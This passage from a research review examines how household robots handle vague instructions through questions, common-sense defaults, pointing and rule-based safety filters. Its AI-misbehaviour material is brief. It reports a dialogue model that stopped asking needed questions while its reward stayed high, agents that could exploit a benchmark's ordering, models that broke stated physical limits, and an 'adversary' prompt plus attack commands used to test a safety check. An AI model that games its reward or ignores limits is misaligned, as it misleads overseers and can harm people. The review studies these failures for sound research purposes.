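1. A large language model wrote dialogues about photographs of similar objects, such as two blocks that differ only in colour. Each dialogue had an ambiguous instruction, questions with answers, and the complete instruction that followed from them. The dialogue model learned from these.
2. A person controlled the arm remotely to give 10 demonstrations of each task, all with complete instructions. The action model and the connecting module learned from these, while the dialogue model stayed frozen.

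In the first stage, the dialogue model also learned to end each output with one of four markers, which a simple program reads. One marker means the instruction is ambiguous, and the program waits for the user to answer a question. Once the user has answered enough questions, the model writes out the complete instruction with a marker that means the instruction is clear. The program then feeds this instruction back to the model. If the object is in view, the model replies with the "act" marker, the only one that starts the arm. Otherwise, it replies with the "refuse" marker.

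The eight tasks were putting one of three fruits on a plate, pouring water from one of three cups, and stacking two blocks in either order. The system received ambiguous instructions and, over 20 trials per task, succeeded in 95.0% of the fruit trials, 98.3% of the pouring trials and 90.0% of the stacking trials. The VLA π0 received complete instructions and succeeded in 91.7%, 93.3% and 57.5%, respectively.

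π0 already had the information that Lin and colleagues' system needed to ask for, so the gap reflects how well each system moves, not whether it asks. A fairer test paired π0 with a separate vision-language model of 72 billion parameters, which handled the dialogue. When the object was on the table, this pair succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and the integrated system in 27. When the object was absent, both refused every time. The integrated system did as well with a much smaller dialogue model, which is useful on a robot, but a difference of two trials in 30 is too small to justify combining the parts.

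The results are also evidence against training all the components together. When Lin and colleagues let the dialogue model keep learning during the second stage, the system failed all 60 trials. They attribute this to interference with what the model had learned about ambiguity. However, half of those trials used complete instructions, which required no questions, so the damage must have extended beyond handling ambiguity. The system also failed all 60 trials when they froze the dialogue model but didn't train the connecting module. When they froze the model and trained the module, the system succeeded in 55 of 60.

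Their robot could learn to talk and to move separately because every object was in view on a table, so it could finish asking before it moved. This avoided the difficulty in Ask-to-Act, where looking and asking depend on each other. Even after a clear answer, the arm can still fail to find the object. The success rate on the apple task fell from 95% to 80% when a pomegranate was next to the apple.

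### Who answers during training

No person could answer all the questions a policy asks while learning over 50 million steps. In Ask-to-Act, a language model with complete information about the scene generates the answers before training starts. In Ask-to-Clarify, a language model writes both sides of the training dialogues, but people answer the robot's questions in the trials.

These simulated users know exactly what they want and describe it in the robot's terms. A real person asked "is it the red cup?" may say no because they would call the cup orange. A policy trained on perfect answers has never had to recover from a misleading one, so it will probably rule out the right cup and carry on. People also say things like "the one I had this morning", which a yes-or-no format does not allow. The format also makes question counts hard to interpret, since "which cup?" could replace three guesses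 about colour.

*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) makes the simulated user somewhat more lifelike. A language model plays the user, with a persona and a goal that it doesn't disclose. It gets a short written summary of what the robot is doing and has found, but not the robot's camera feed. This allows for a user who doesn't know everything about the scene, though the user is still a language model instructed to behave like a person.

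The block-building data avoids this problem on the asking side, because real people decided what was unclear and wrote the questions. But workers had to write a question whenever they marked an instruction as unclear, which may have encouraged some of them to guess instead.

### The reward as a price list

Designers who use reinforcement learning still have to decide how heavily to penalize questions, and they do so when they set the reward. In Ask-to-Act, success earns a reward of 10, and each question beyond the budget incurs a penalty of 0.05, plus 0.01 for the step. An extra question therefore makes up for its penalties if it raises the chance of success by 0.6 percentage points, or by less if it also helps with a subgoal. With penalties this small, it isn't surprising that the policy asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed.

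Ramrakhya and colleagues varied the budget from the minimum number of questions to four above the minimum. Policies with larger budgets asked more questions and succeeded more often. The designers therefore largely chose the asking rate, as they do when they set a threshold or an explicit penalty for asking. An owner can change a threshold in a moment, but each of these budgets required a separately trained policy. A policy that took the budget as an input might avoid this retraining, but the researchers did not test one.

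A model can also stop asking enough questions while its overall reward stays high, so someone who monitors only the reward could easily miss the problem. The only detailed evidence for this comes from dialogue without a robot. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to work out which object a speaker meant, in cases that needed up to three questions. In one reinforcement learning run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its reward was still 0.881, not far below the 0.938 of a model that almost always asked the right number.

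### Ambiguities that training did not cover

The same experiments show that a model can learn when to ask in cases like those it was trained on. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that did. After training, one version asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones.

This skill is much less certain to extend to new kinds of ambiguity. The new tasks in Ask-to-Act contain more objects or new combinations of differences, but the differences are still in appearance, location and size. Even this moderate change reduced the success rate by 25 points. A policy that has only practised these questions has no way to ask who owns a bowl, what "deal with the cup" means or whether it may carry soup over a laptop. Someone would have to design the reward to treat such questions as useful, and so would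 need to think of the constraint before training began.

Training can also teach a policy patterns unrelated to ambiguity. Every Ask-to-Act task needs at least one question, so a policy could learn to ask after every instruction, and the benchmark would not reveal it. Ask-to-Clarify is slightly better on this point because its system was also tested with complete instructions, succeeding in 27 of 30 trials. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026), which tests a robot's questions separately from its navigation, always shows the wrong objects before the right one, and its designers warn that an agent could exploit this order.

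*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of this problem in an embodied setting. It tests whether agents that answer questions about their surroundings decline to answer when a question is ambiguous or lacks information. Fine-tuning brought only superficial gains because the models relied on cues in the wording rather than on visual input. Those cues don't help with the two bowls, where the ambiguity comes from the scene.

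Work on text has not settled whether the skill of asking transfers to new situations either. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains language models to ask about ambiguous questions in financial tables and other documents, with GPT-4o simulating a user who knows the true intent. To test whether the method carries over to another dataset, it trains a new model on that dataset. This shows that the training method works on more than one dataset, but a household robot would need the skill itself to transfer, because retraining it for every new kind of vague instruction would be impractical.

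## Filling in missing details from common sense and from looking

People leave out many details that a robot shouldn't need to ask about, because any competent helper would know them. If someone asks for water and the robot replies "into the cup or onto the plate?", the speaker has gained nothing by being brief. Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, make a similar case for robots that tidy up. Asking the owner about each object is burdensome, and the robot can reasonably rely on general knowledge of how people behave until it is told otherwise. An owner who wants to give instructions also has less to explain.

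An agent can get the missing detail from a language model, a closer look, or both. The foundational experiments date from 2019 to 2023, so their scores are outdated, but several of the problems found in them remain.

### Filling an empty slot

Once Chen and colleagues' system has parsed "pour me some water" and found the destination blank, it tries each object that the camera has detected in the blank. It turns the results into short sentences, such as "pour water to the cup" and "pour water to the scissors", and a language model works out how probable each one is:

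P(sentence) = P(first word) × P(second word | first word) × P(third word | first two words) × …

The robot acts on the most probable sentence. The model learned from more than 150,000 recipes and about 14,000 descriptions of steps in cooking videos, so "common sense" here means what people tend to write about cooking.

The test used complete commands that crowd workers had rated for plausibility from 1 to 5, with five ratings per command. Each test case combined one command that averaged above 4 with five that averaged below 2, and the language model had to pick the plausible one. It succeeded in 70% of cases across 11 kitchen verbs, compared with 62% for a method that only counted how often words appeared in the same sentence and 15% for random guessing. Results varied a lot by verb. The language model reached 94% on "fill", but on "pour", the verb in the paper's opening example, it scored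 60% and word counting scored 74%.

The test left out every command with a middling rating, and each case had exactly one good answer, so it couldn't show what happens when two answers are good, as with the two bowls. The system would pick the more probable sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest dialogue for such cases as future work. A current language model would probably choose the cup almost every time, but the most common way to complete a command may still not be what this speaker meant.

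### Weighing general knowledge against evidence

A language model can also supply odds and leave the conclusion to a calculation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LAMPP*, use Bayes' rule for this:

P(y | x) ∝ P(y) × P(x | y)

Here x is what the robot observes and y is a possible state of the world. The first factor on the right, the prior, comes from the language model. The second, the probability of x if y is true, comes from the robot's perception. To get the prior, Li and colleagues gave GPT-3 a statement that a certain room has a certain object, then compared the probabilities of "plausible" and "implausible" as the next word.

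Suppose a user says "put the mug back where it belongs", and on the way to the kitchen the robot passes a row of mugs on an office shelf. With invented numbers, the update is:

| Where the mug belongs | Prior | Chance of seeing the row | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen cupboard | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.22 |
| Office shelf | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Bathroom shelf | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

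The products add up to 0.160, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The robot first favoured the kitchen and now favours the office.

An overconfident prior can also make an unusual household hard to recognise, even when the evidence is in plain view. If the language model had given 0.90 to the kitchen, 0.02 to the office and 0.08 to the bathroom, the same row of mugs would raise the office's probability only to 0.20, and the mug would go to the kitchen.

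Li and colleagues tested the method on finding objects in simulated homes. The robot had a map that named the rooms but not their contents. It went to the likeliest room first, and when it saw a possible match, it combined the detection confidence with the prior to decide whether to stop. The average success rate across object types rose from 52.7% to 66.5%. It rose by 33 points for televisions but did not improve for plants, presumably because a plant can be in almost any room.

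Most of the improvement seems to have come from trying the right room first. A simpler version, where the language model only listed the rooms in order, reached 61.2%. When every search counted equally, instead of every type of object, the two methods scored almost the same, at 65.3% and 65.9%.

GPT-3 helped less with the order of steps in a task. In a separate test on instructional videos, it tended to return the steps in the order the prompt listed them, and the share of steps identified correctly rose by only one or two points.

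Current models have gaps in their knowledge of where objects go within a room. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) found that the room layouts produced by Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B did not follow the real differences between types of room. The study covers only four room types, two models of similar size, and objects that stand on or near the floor. The result is compatible with the earlier one, since knowing that a television is probably in the living room is easier than knowing which wall it stands against.

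### Looking before deciding

General knowledge is no help if the robot lacks the fact that the knowledge applies to. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to tidy a desk with a model sports car on it, half hidden by a bag. Most people would put away a toy but leave an elaborate Lego model on display, and a wide photograph of the desk may not show which it is. Their system deals with this in five steps:

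1. The robot receives a list of the objects on the desk and an instruction to clean it.
2. GPT-4 considers how to treat each object and what would change the answer. For the car, it asks whether somebody built it from Lego.
3. GPT-4 chooses the most useful of five angles (front, back, left, right or top), and the robot takes a close-up from there.
4. A vision-language model answers the question from the close-up, and the system adds the answer to its notes. Steps 2 to 4 can repeat.
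5. GPT-4 chooses an action from a list, in this case leaving the car alone.

The questions go to the camera, so the owner hears none of them.

For a larger test, 51 people photographed 70 cluttered surfaces, mostly office desks, and took close-ups of each object from the five angles. The resulting dataset, MessySurfaces, has 308 objects. A language model wrote five possible states for each object, each with a matching action. For example, a cup with a drink in it goes on a coaster, and a cracked cup goes in the bin. Five annotators looked at the photographs and chose the best option for each object, and the majority's choice counted as the correct answer. They agreed 67% of the time on average. Kwon and colleagues dropped another 16 objects because most annotators thought that none of the options fitted.

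They report average gains of 12.9% on this dataset and 15% on a real robot arm, and attribute them to active perception, which means choosing where to look. Each figure is the average of three comparisons, here in percentage points:

| The full system compared with | MessySurfaces | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| No questions and no close-ups | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Plain factual questions, such as the cup's colour | 5 | 13.5 |
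| The same kind of questions, answered from the wide photograph | 6 | 18 |
| Average | 12.9 | 15 |

Only the last comparison before the average isolates the effect of the close-ups. On MessySurfaces, they added 6 points, which could be chance. The only statistically clear result there was the 27.7-point gain from asking and looking together. The robot arm handled only 11 objects, so a difference of 18 points is two objects, and the researchers had picked objects whose proper treatment would be obvious.

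The model that read the photographs was a large part of the problem. It answered 52% of the follow-up questions correctly from the wide view and 56% from the angle GPT-4 recommended. A plain front view did as well as the recommended angle. When people answered the questions in the model's place, the system matched human performance on the 11 objects used with the robot arm. Vision-language models have improved since 2023, so a robot would probably get more information from the same close-ups now.

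Newer systems also have more freedom in where they look. *I-Perceive* (2026) takes a written description of what the robot needs to see and predicts a full camera position and direction, whereas the 2023 system had five fixed angles. *MessyNav* (2026) lets a robot move obstacles in a cluttered room after a vision-language model judges how to treat each object. The paper warns that poor light impairs this judgement and that some errors, such as toppling something fragile, may be irreversible. A robot that moves somebody's bag to look behind it can also break an unstated constraint while trying to find out what the constraints are.

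Kwon and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to ask only questions that could be answered from a photograph, and not to ask whether an object was in use. The robot therefore doesn't have to interrupt the owner, but it can learn only what is visible, which excludes who owns the Lego car.

### Whether households share their defaults

The case for inferring missing details from common sense assumes that people share that common sense. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) provided an early test of this assumption for tidying. Their simulated robot has to tidy a house without being told what is out of place, so they first had to find out what people consider tidy.

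The researchers recruited 372 people online. In each task, participants saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and said where in the room the object belongs, where it might end up in an untidy house, and where it would be unlikely to be in either a tidy or untidy house. The researchers collected ten answers for every combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 types of room, which took participants over 1,600 hours in total.

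About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement on a standard scale, even after the researchers kept only the eight most consistent of every ten answers. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and less about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which might go in a cupboard, on a counter or in the fridge.

Even a simulated robot with perfect knowledge of the survey, which put every object in a place that most people had approved, satisfied only about 65% of the annotators on average. Roughly a third of them would not have called a typical placement correct. The annotators were judging imaginary rooms, though, and people may be more or less tolerant about their own cupboards, so the share who would mind at home may be different.

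Without extra training, RoBERTa, a language model of the time, ranked the possible places no better than chance, scoring 0.42 out of 1 compared with 0.46 for random ranking. After training on some groups of objects, it scored 0.81 on groups it had not seen. A model can therefore learn from the survey answers, but it learns the majority's preferences. The complete robot got 23% of unfamiliar objects into the right place and tidied the whole house in about 1% of attempts. Current models should do better, but they can't raise the 65% by much, because that figure reflects disagreement among people.

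Later work still uses these answers, but some of it discards the disagreement among them. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) notes that annotators often accept different places for the same object, then merges their answers into one artificial user. This user keeps pans in the top cabinet because that was the most frequent answer, and the robot gets no credit for other places that annotators accepted. A robot could do well on this test by learning the most common answers, so a high score wouldn't show that it understands an individual.

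*Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) keeps more of the variety. It furnishes simulated homes at random, with probabilities based on rankings from ten annotators per object. But it combines the annotators' rankings, so no home reflects the consistent habits of one owner. Some rankings are also strange. One example ranks the carpet first and the fridge second as the proper place for a multiport hub in a kitchen, which suggests that some combinations of object and room had no sensible answer.

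According to *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025), people organise their homes by four considerations: what is practical in the space, what is convenient given their habits, which things belong together, and what is appropriate by common sense. A language model can probably supply much of the information about the last two, and a camera helps with the first. Habits vary from person to person, so the robot has to observe them or be told about them.

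Kwon and colleagues found the same limit when they examined objects on which both GPT-4 and a person taking the same test had disagreed with the majority. Two of these were a game controller, which the majority wanted to leave as it was, and a keyboard, which they wanted to clean. To explain these answers, a participant suggested that the controller's owner accepts some dust and the keyboard's owner accepts no dirt. When the researchers added such preferences to the prompt, accuracy on seven test questions improved by 86%. GPT-4 can evidently follow a stated preference, but it could hardly have worked out from a photograph of a dusty keyboard how much dust the owner tolerates.

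### Learning from what one user does

A robot that stays with one person can replace general defaults with personal ones. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a small model that learns where one user puts things and queries a language model only when its own prediction is uncertain. It can also leave an object unplaced, which is sensible when neither the user's habits nor common sense makes the right place clear. The paper's benchmark is synthetic, though, with users and homes written by a language model.

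*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) infers a person's preferences from which tasks they do alone and which they hand to the robot. The robot watches the user, and GPT-5.4 rates the demands of each task as low, medium or high on 15 criteria, including heavy lifting, reaching overhead, bending and memory. A simple statistical model then learns which demands distinguish the delegated tasks from the others, so the user doesn't have to demonstrate or explain a preference.

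When the user makes a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry", GPT-5.4 proposes ten things that the robot could do and scores how relevant each is to the scene and to the user's recent activities. The preference model estimates how likely the user is to want help with it, and the system multiplies the two:

overall score = relevance × preference.

For example, if picking up a sock has a relevance of 0.8 and a preference score of 0.9, its combined score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Moving a shirt might be more relevant, at 0.9, but with a preference score of 0.3 its combined score would be only 0.27. The robot then asks the user to choose between the two highest-scoring candidates, which is a much narrower question than "what would you like me to do?"

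Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with three sets of videos, in which the user had previously asked for help with reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things. All three sets ended with the same person at the same washing machine, making the same request. The robot most often suggested moving a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer after the reaching videos, picking up a sock from the floor after the bending videos, and fetching the detergent after the lifting videos. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of its two suggestions both matched the user's pattern and helped to get the wash started. Without the preference score, neither suggestion involved reaching high in 7 of the 10 trials where one should have, and neither involved heavy lifting in 6 of 10.

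These are good results for a current model on a difficult request, but the test was narrow. The ten trials in each set repeated the same videos, so they measure how consistent the system is rather than how well it would suit ten people. The researchers themselves decided which suggestions were reasonable, and they have not yet run a user study. Suggestions took an average of between 56 and 76 seconds to produce, so users may find it quicker to say exactly what they want done. With less reasoning, the average fell to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the number of good trials also fell, to 25.

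The method also assumes that a person's behaviour has the expected cause. If a user carried the detergent because the robot was in another room, the system would still count this as evidence that they like to carry things themselves.

### Pointing at "that"

Some instructions don't name the object because the speaker is pointing at it. When someone says "bring me that", the robot can infer little from common sense and needs to see where the person is pointing. Linguists call this kind of reference exophora, because "that" refers to something outside the text.

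The system in *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) gathers such evidence before it asks a question. If the user is out of view, the robot turns toward the user's voice. It then compares the user's words and posture with a previously made map of 114 objects, so it can consider objects it can't currently see. Each object gets three probabilities. The first reflects how well the object matches the words, and the second reflects how close it lies to the line from the user's eye through the wrist. The third uses the Japanese words for "this" and "that", which indicate whether something is near the speaker, near the listener or far from both. The system multiplies the three and gives the five best candidates to GPT-4o, which either chooses one or asks a single question.

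The researchers tried 30 instructions at each of three levels of detail in a room furnished like a home. People standing where the robot stood did the same task:

| Instruction | Robot, no question | Robot, one question | Person, no question | Person, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

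The question helped most when the instruction gave the least information, but the robot still did much worse after asking than people did without asking. One reason is that its initial candidates often left out the right object. For "bring me that", the robot's top five included the right object in only 47% of cases before it asked, compared with 97% for people. The questions could also be poor, and GPT-4o repeatedly asked what the object was used for. Oyama and colleagues add that people may have followed the speaker's gaze, which the robot did not use.

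When the user started out of view, turning toward the voice raised overall success from 32% to 53%, the same as when the user was visible throughout. The robot located the voice closely enough in every trial, though it might not do so next to a running tap. The map is a weaker point, because the system has trouble with objects moved since the robot made it.

Newer models still misread gestures. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (2026) found that multimodal models often choose whatever is next to the finger in the image, or ignore the gesture. In one photograph, the user points at a white jacket, but perspective makes the finger appear closer to a brown one, and Gemini 3 Pro consistently gets it wrong. Special training helped a smaller model correct more than half of such failures. *Beyond Language* (2026) reports scores of 0.639 and 0.750 out of 1 for its own method on the two tasks in a set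 of over 15,000 pointing examples. All of those examples are still images of a clearly extended index finger, but a person whose arms are full of laundry may only be able to nod.

*DeicticVLA* (2026) avoids this difficulty by having the user click on a camera image. A single robot policy can accept words, clicks or both. A click is much easier to interpret than a pointing finger, but the user needs a screen.

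### Defaults that nobody notices

Counting only the questions a robot asks misses the errors it makes when it infers a preference instead. Suppose that keeping medicine in the bathroom cabinet suits 65 households in 100. If the robot asks, all 100 have to answer one question. If it applies the default, 65 are spared the question and 35 get the wrong result every time until somebody corrects the robot. These errors don't even out over time, as occasional bad guesses would, because they keep affecting the same households.

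This is tolerable for a mug, since the owner will notice and can correct the robot. Other mistakes leave no trace, as when the robot borrows Anna's bowl, washes it and puts it back. Asking can be tiresome, but it at least lets people know that there was a decision to make.

Tests based on majority answers miss this problem for the same reason. A robot that always does what most people want can get full marks while failing the same minority every time. The annotators for MessySurfaces were also all English speakers in the United States or Britain, so its majority may not be the majority elsewhere. (How well language models match people's expectations about norms is a separate question, and some dangers call for fixed limits whatever most people do.)

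A robot could state its assumptions as it works, for example by saying "I put the mugs in the kitchen cupboard". The user can ignore the statement if the assumption is right and correct it if it is wrong, which is less trouble than answering a question each time. Aliasghari and Nejat's system can do something similar by giving the reason for a suggestion, such as having seen the user in the laundry room two minutes earlier. But announcing every default would make the robot talk too much, so it would have to pick the ones people are likely to disagree about. It also can't announce a choice that it doesn't represent as one, so a robot with no record of ownership won't mention whose bowl it used.

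## Setting limits that hold whatever the instruction says

A robot that works out its constraints for every request will sometimes get one wrong. If a household heats food three times a day and the robot picks an unsafe container once in a thousand times, it will make that mistake about once a year. Asking the user is not a reliable safeguard, because a distracted user may answer "either" when the robot asks which bowl to heat. Some designers therefore set the most important limits once, separately from any task, and have every request or movement checked against them.

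Planners without such limits have a poor safety record. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight agents on an early benchmark refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. On another benchmark, many agents could perceive a hazard but did not plan safely. Newer models probably refuse more often, but the second result suggests that recognizing a hazard is not enough to make an agent avoid it.

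### Rules in ordinary language

One design is a robot constitution, a list of rules for safe behaviour that goes at the start of a model's prompt. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are a short and abstract example. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generate much longer lists from pictures of homes and offices, so that the rules cover hazards that few people would think to write down. The process has four steps:

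1. It starts with a frame from a video of an everyday task, filmed by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. A vision-language model suggests something that would make the scene more hazardous, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator adds it.
3. The vision-language model invents several situations that fit the new picture. For each one it writes good, neutral and bad instructions, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
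4. A merging step goes through the rules and keeps each one only if it adds something new and causes no ethical conflict with those already on the list.

A language model can then amend the rules. It looks for a case that a rule handles badly, rewrites the rule to cover that case, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which, read strictly, rules out life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

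To check an instruction, a model receives the constitution, a picture and a description of the situation, and decides whether the instruction breaks a rule. Given an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on, it cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove. Sermanet and colleagues built only the check, but they propose running it in a separate, secure "safety brain" that can block commands from the main model.

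Sermanet and colleagues argue that it is useful for a model to write down rules it already knows, because models differ in what they know, and the small, fast models suited to robots may know less about safety. People can also read a written rule before the robot uses it, and change it if it doesn't suit their home.

### How well the rules match people's judgements

The same process produced ASIMOV, a benchmark for this kind of judgement. Part of it consists of the altered pictures and their instructions. Another part comes from injury reports by about 100 hospital emergency departments in the United States, which a language model turned into short scenes with safe and unsafe actions. There are also written dilemmas, and a set of pictures that the researchers collected by hand so that the answer depends on what is in view. "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what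 "this" is. (The constitutions generated from pictures did not use the injury reports, although the method allows it.)

The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people provided 1,140 labels marking instructions as undesirable or not. The model classifies each instruction by whether it is undesirable or, when given a constitution, by whether it violates the rules. The alignment score is the percentage of instructions on which the model's answer matches the human label, so guessing scores about 50%.

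Sermanet and colleagues also ran an "adversary" version, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. This simulates a compromised model. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro include:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
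| "Good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, merged | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is an average of the two modes, and most of its advantage over having no constitution comes from the adversary mode. For a model working normally, the best-ranked constitution added 4.1 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because the constitution was the best of 339 and the two conditions used different questions. One generated list of 32 rules scored 79.1% in normal mode, worse than no rules.

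The effect also depended on the model. On the injury questions, the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. A list of six generated rules raised Gemini's score to 94.7%. A household therefore can't assume that a constitution tested on one model will work equally well on another.

The adversary results show a tradeoff between general and specific rules. The "good person" constitution had the highest normal score in the table, but it depends on how the model interprets "good", and its score fell by 27 points when the prompt reversed that interpretation. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" needs much less interpretation. But specific rules cover fewer situations, so the list has to be long, and few people will review 298,000 characters before using a robot in their kitchen. A prompt of that length also slows the robot down.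 The science-fiction list scored only two points lower on average and was 24 times shorter.

Amending the constitutions makes this choice harder to control. It substantially raised the scores of several constitutions, but it also made the rules wordier, more general and more alike.

In a further test, the separate check reviewed seven commands that would make a self-driving car do something dangerous, such as run a stop sign. The commands came from earlier successful attacks on a language model. With some constitutions, the check rejected all seven. It also rejected all seven without a constitution when it was prompted to reason first and warned that the situation was real. The second review itself may therefore matter as much as the rules. Because all seven commands were dangerous, a check that refused everything would also have scored 100%.

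### Models that break rules they have been given

Later versions of ASIMOV test more directly whether a model can apply a limit. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 generated pictures with constraints. Five people rated each scenario and video, and the researchers dropped any that the raters disagreed on too much.

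In the constraint test, the prompt states a limit of the robot's body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asks the model to point to the objects the robot may handle. The model fails if it points to any forbidden object. The models available in September 2025 failed in 38.6% to 75% of cases. By contrast, the three largest models identified the likely injury in over 90% of the written scenarios.

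These instructions were complete, since the prompt stated the limit. The models either misjudged what they saw or didn't connect it to the rule, and a household robot could make the same mistake with a rule about metal bowls. More reasoning generally helped, especially in smaller models. Jindal and colleagues also trained a model on 200 examples in which it listed every object and marked whether each one met the constraint. The trained model had a lower failure rate than any of the others. The training did not significantly affect how accurately it pointed, which matters because a model could get a perfect score on this measure by pointing at nothing.

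The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether models that direct a VLA refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible and request human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their new model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes when the area is clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, adds that passing a benchmark like ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify the whole machine or settle what it may do at a particular site.

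### From a sentence to an inequality

A different design uses a language model to list the limits and a controller to enforce them. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls its version a semantic safety filter. The filter sits between the motors and the source of the robot's commands, which may be a person at the controls or a trained policy. One limit could be "do not carry a full cup over a laptop".

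The system first needs to know what is on the table. It combines 50 to 200 images from a depth camera into a three-dimensional map, in which each object is a cloud of points with a label from a fixed list. For each object, it then queries GPT-4o several times about whether particular positions of the cup would be unsafe, and takes the majority answer. It considers 12 spatial relations, including above, under and around. For a cup of water near a laptop, the result is:

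- a spatial constraint: not above the laptop;
- a behavioural constraint: approach the laptop with caution;
- a pose constraint: limit rotation, so that the water stays in the cup.

"Above the laptop" then has to become a region of space. The system copies the laptop's points upward until they are out of the arm's reach, and fits a smooth rounded shape around the original points and the copy. A formula g gives a number below 1 for any position inside the shape, exactly 1 on its surface and more than 1 outside. If x is the position of the robot's gripper, the rule becomes

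h(x) = g(x) − 1 ≥ 0.

This says where the gripper may be, but the controller also has to slow the arm before it gets to the boundary. It does so by limiting how fast h can fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h).

The function α is zero at the boundary and grows with distance from it. The cup can therefore approach quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets nearer and can't move closer once h reaches zero. If it starts outside the region, it stays outside. Engineers call a function like h a control barrier function.

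As a simplified example, suppose the region is 40 cm across and the cup heads straight for its centre. Let g be (d/20)², where d is the distance to the centre in centimetres, and let α(h) be h², which Brunke and colleagues used in one demonstration. When the cup is 10 cm from the boundary, it can approach at up to about 10 cm per second. At 2 cm, the limit is 0.4 cm per second. For the cautious setting, Brunke and colleagues used a quarter of h², which divides both speeds by four.

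The controller still has to choose a movement. If u_cmd is the commanded motion of the joints and u is the motion that the robot carries out, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² + a penalty for rotation, subject to all the limits.

The filter picks the permitted motion closest to the command. If the user directs the cup toward the laptop at 20 cm per second from 10 cm away, and sideways at 5 cm per second, the filter cuts the speed toward the laptop to about 10 cm per second and doesn't change the sideways speed (this ignores the arm's geometry). It repeats the calculation 45 times a second and includes similar limits to prevent collisions. If the robot is holding a dry sponge, the language model lists no constraint about the laptop, so the sponge may pass over it.

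The limit on rotation is weaker than the others. Brunke and colleagues made it a penalty because a strict limit could leave the controller with no permitted motion. The median rotation speed was about 75% lower with the penalty, but the penalty does not guarantee that the cup stays upright.

### What the filter prevented

The main experiment compared 40 movements under human control in three tabletop scenes. The figures are the average share of time in which the robot broke at least one limit:

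| Held object | Scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water | Books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

Preventing collisions was clearly not enough, since a cup can be held over a laptop without touching it. The researchers counted violations of the same limits that the filter enforced, so the zeros in the last column show that the controller obeyed those limits, but not that the limits were the right ones.

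A separate test of the lists used just over 50 constraints that the researchers considered correct. When GPT-4o produced the whole list at once, it found 78% of them, and only 29% of its suggestions were correct. When it considered one pair of objects at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its suggestions were correct. At that rate, it would add about 33 unnecessary constraints to a scene with 50 real ones. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on this dataset, so GPT-4o would probably miss more constraints in an unfamiliar kitchen.

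In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped a robot running learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a study of people moving a bottle by remote control, those with the filter completed 132 transfers per hour and broke no limits, while those without it completed 120 and were in violation 5% of the time. So the filter did not slow people down, at least in a task where the permitted route was easy to find.

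### Checking a request before the arm moves

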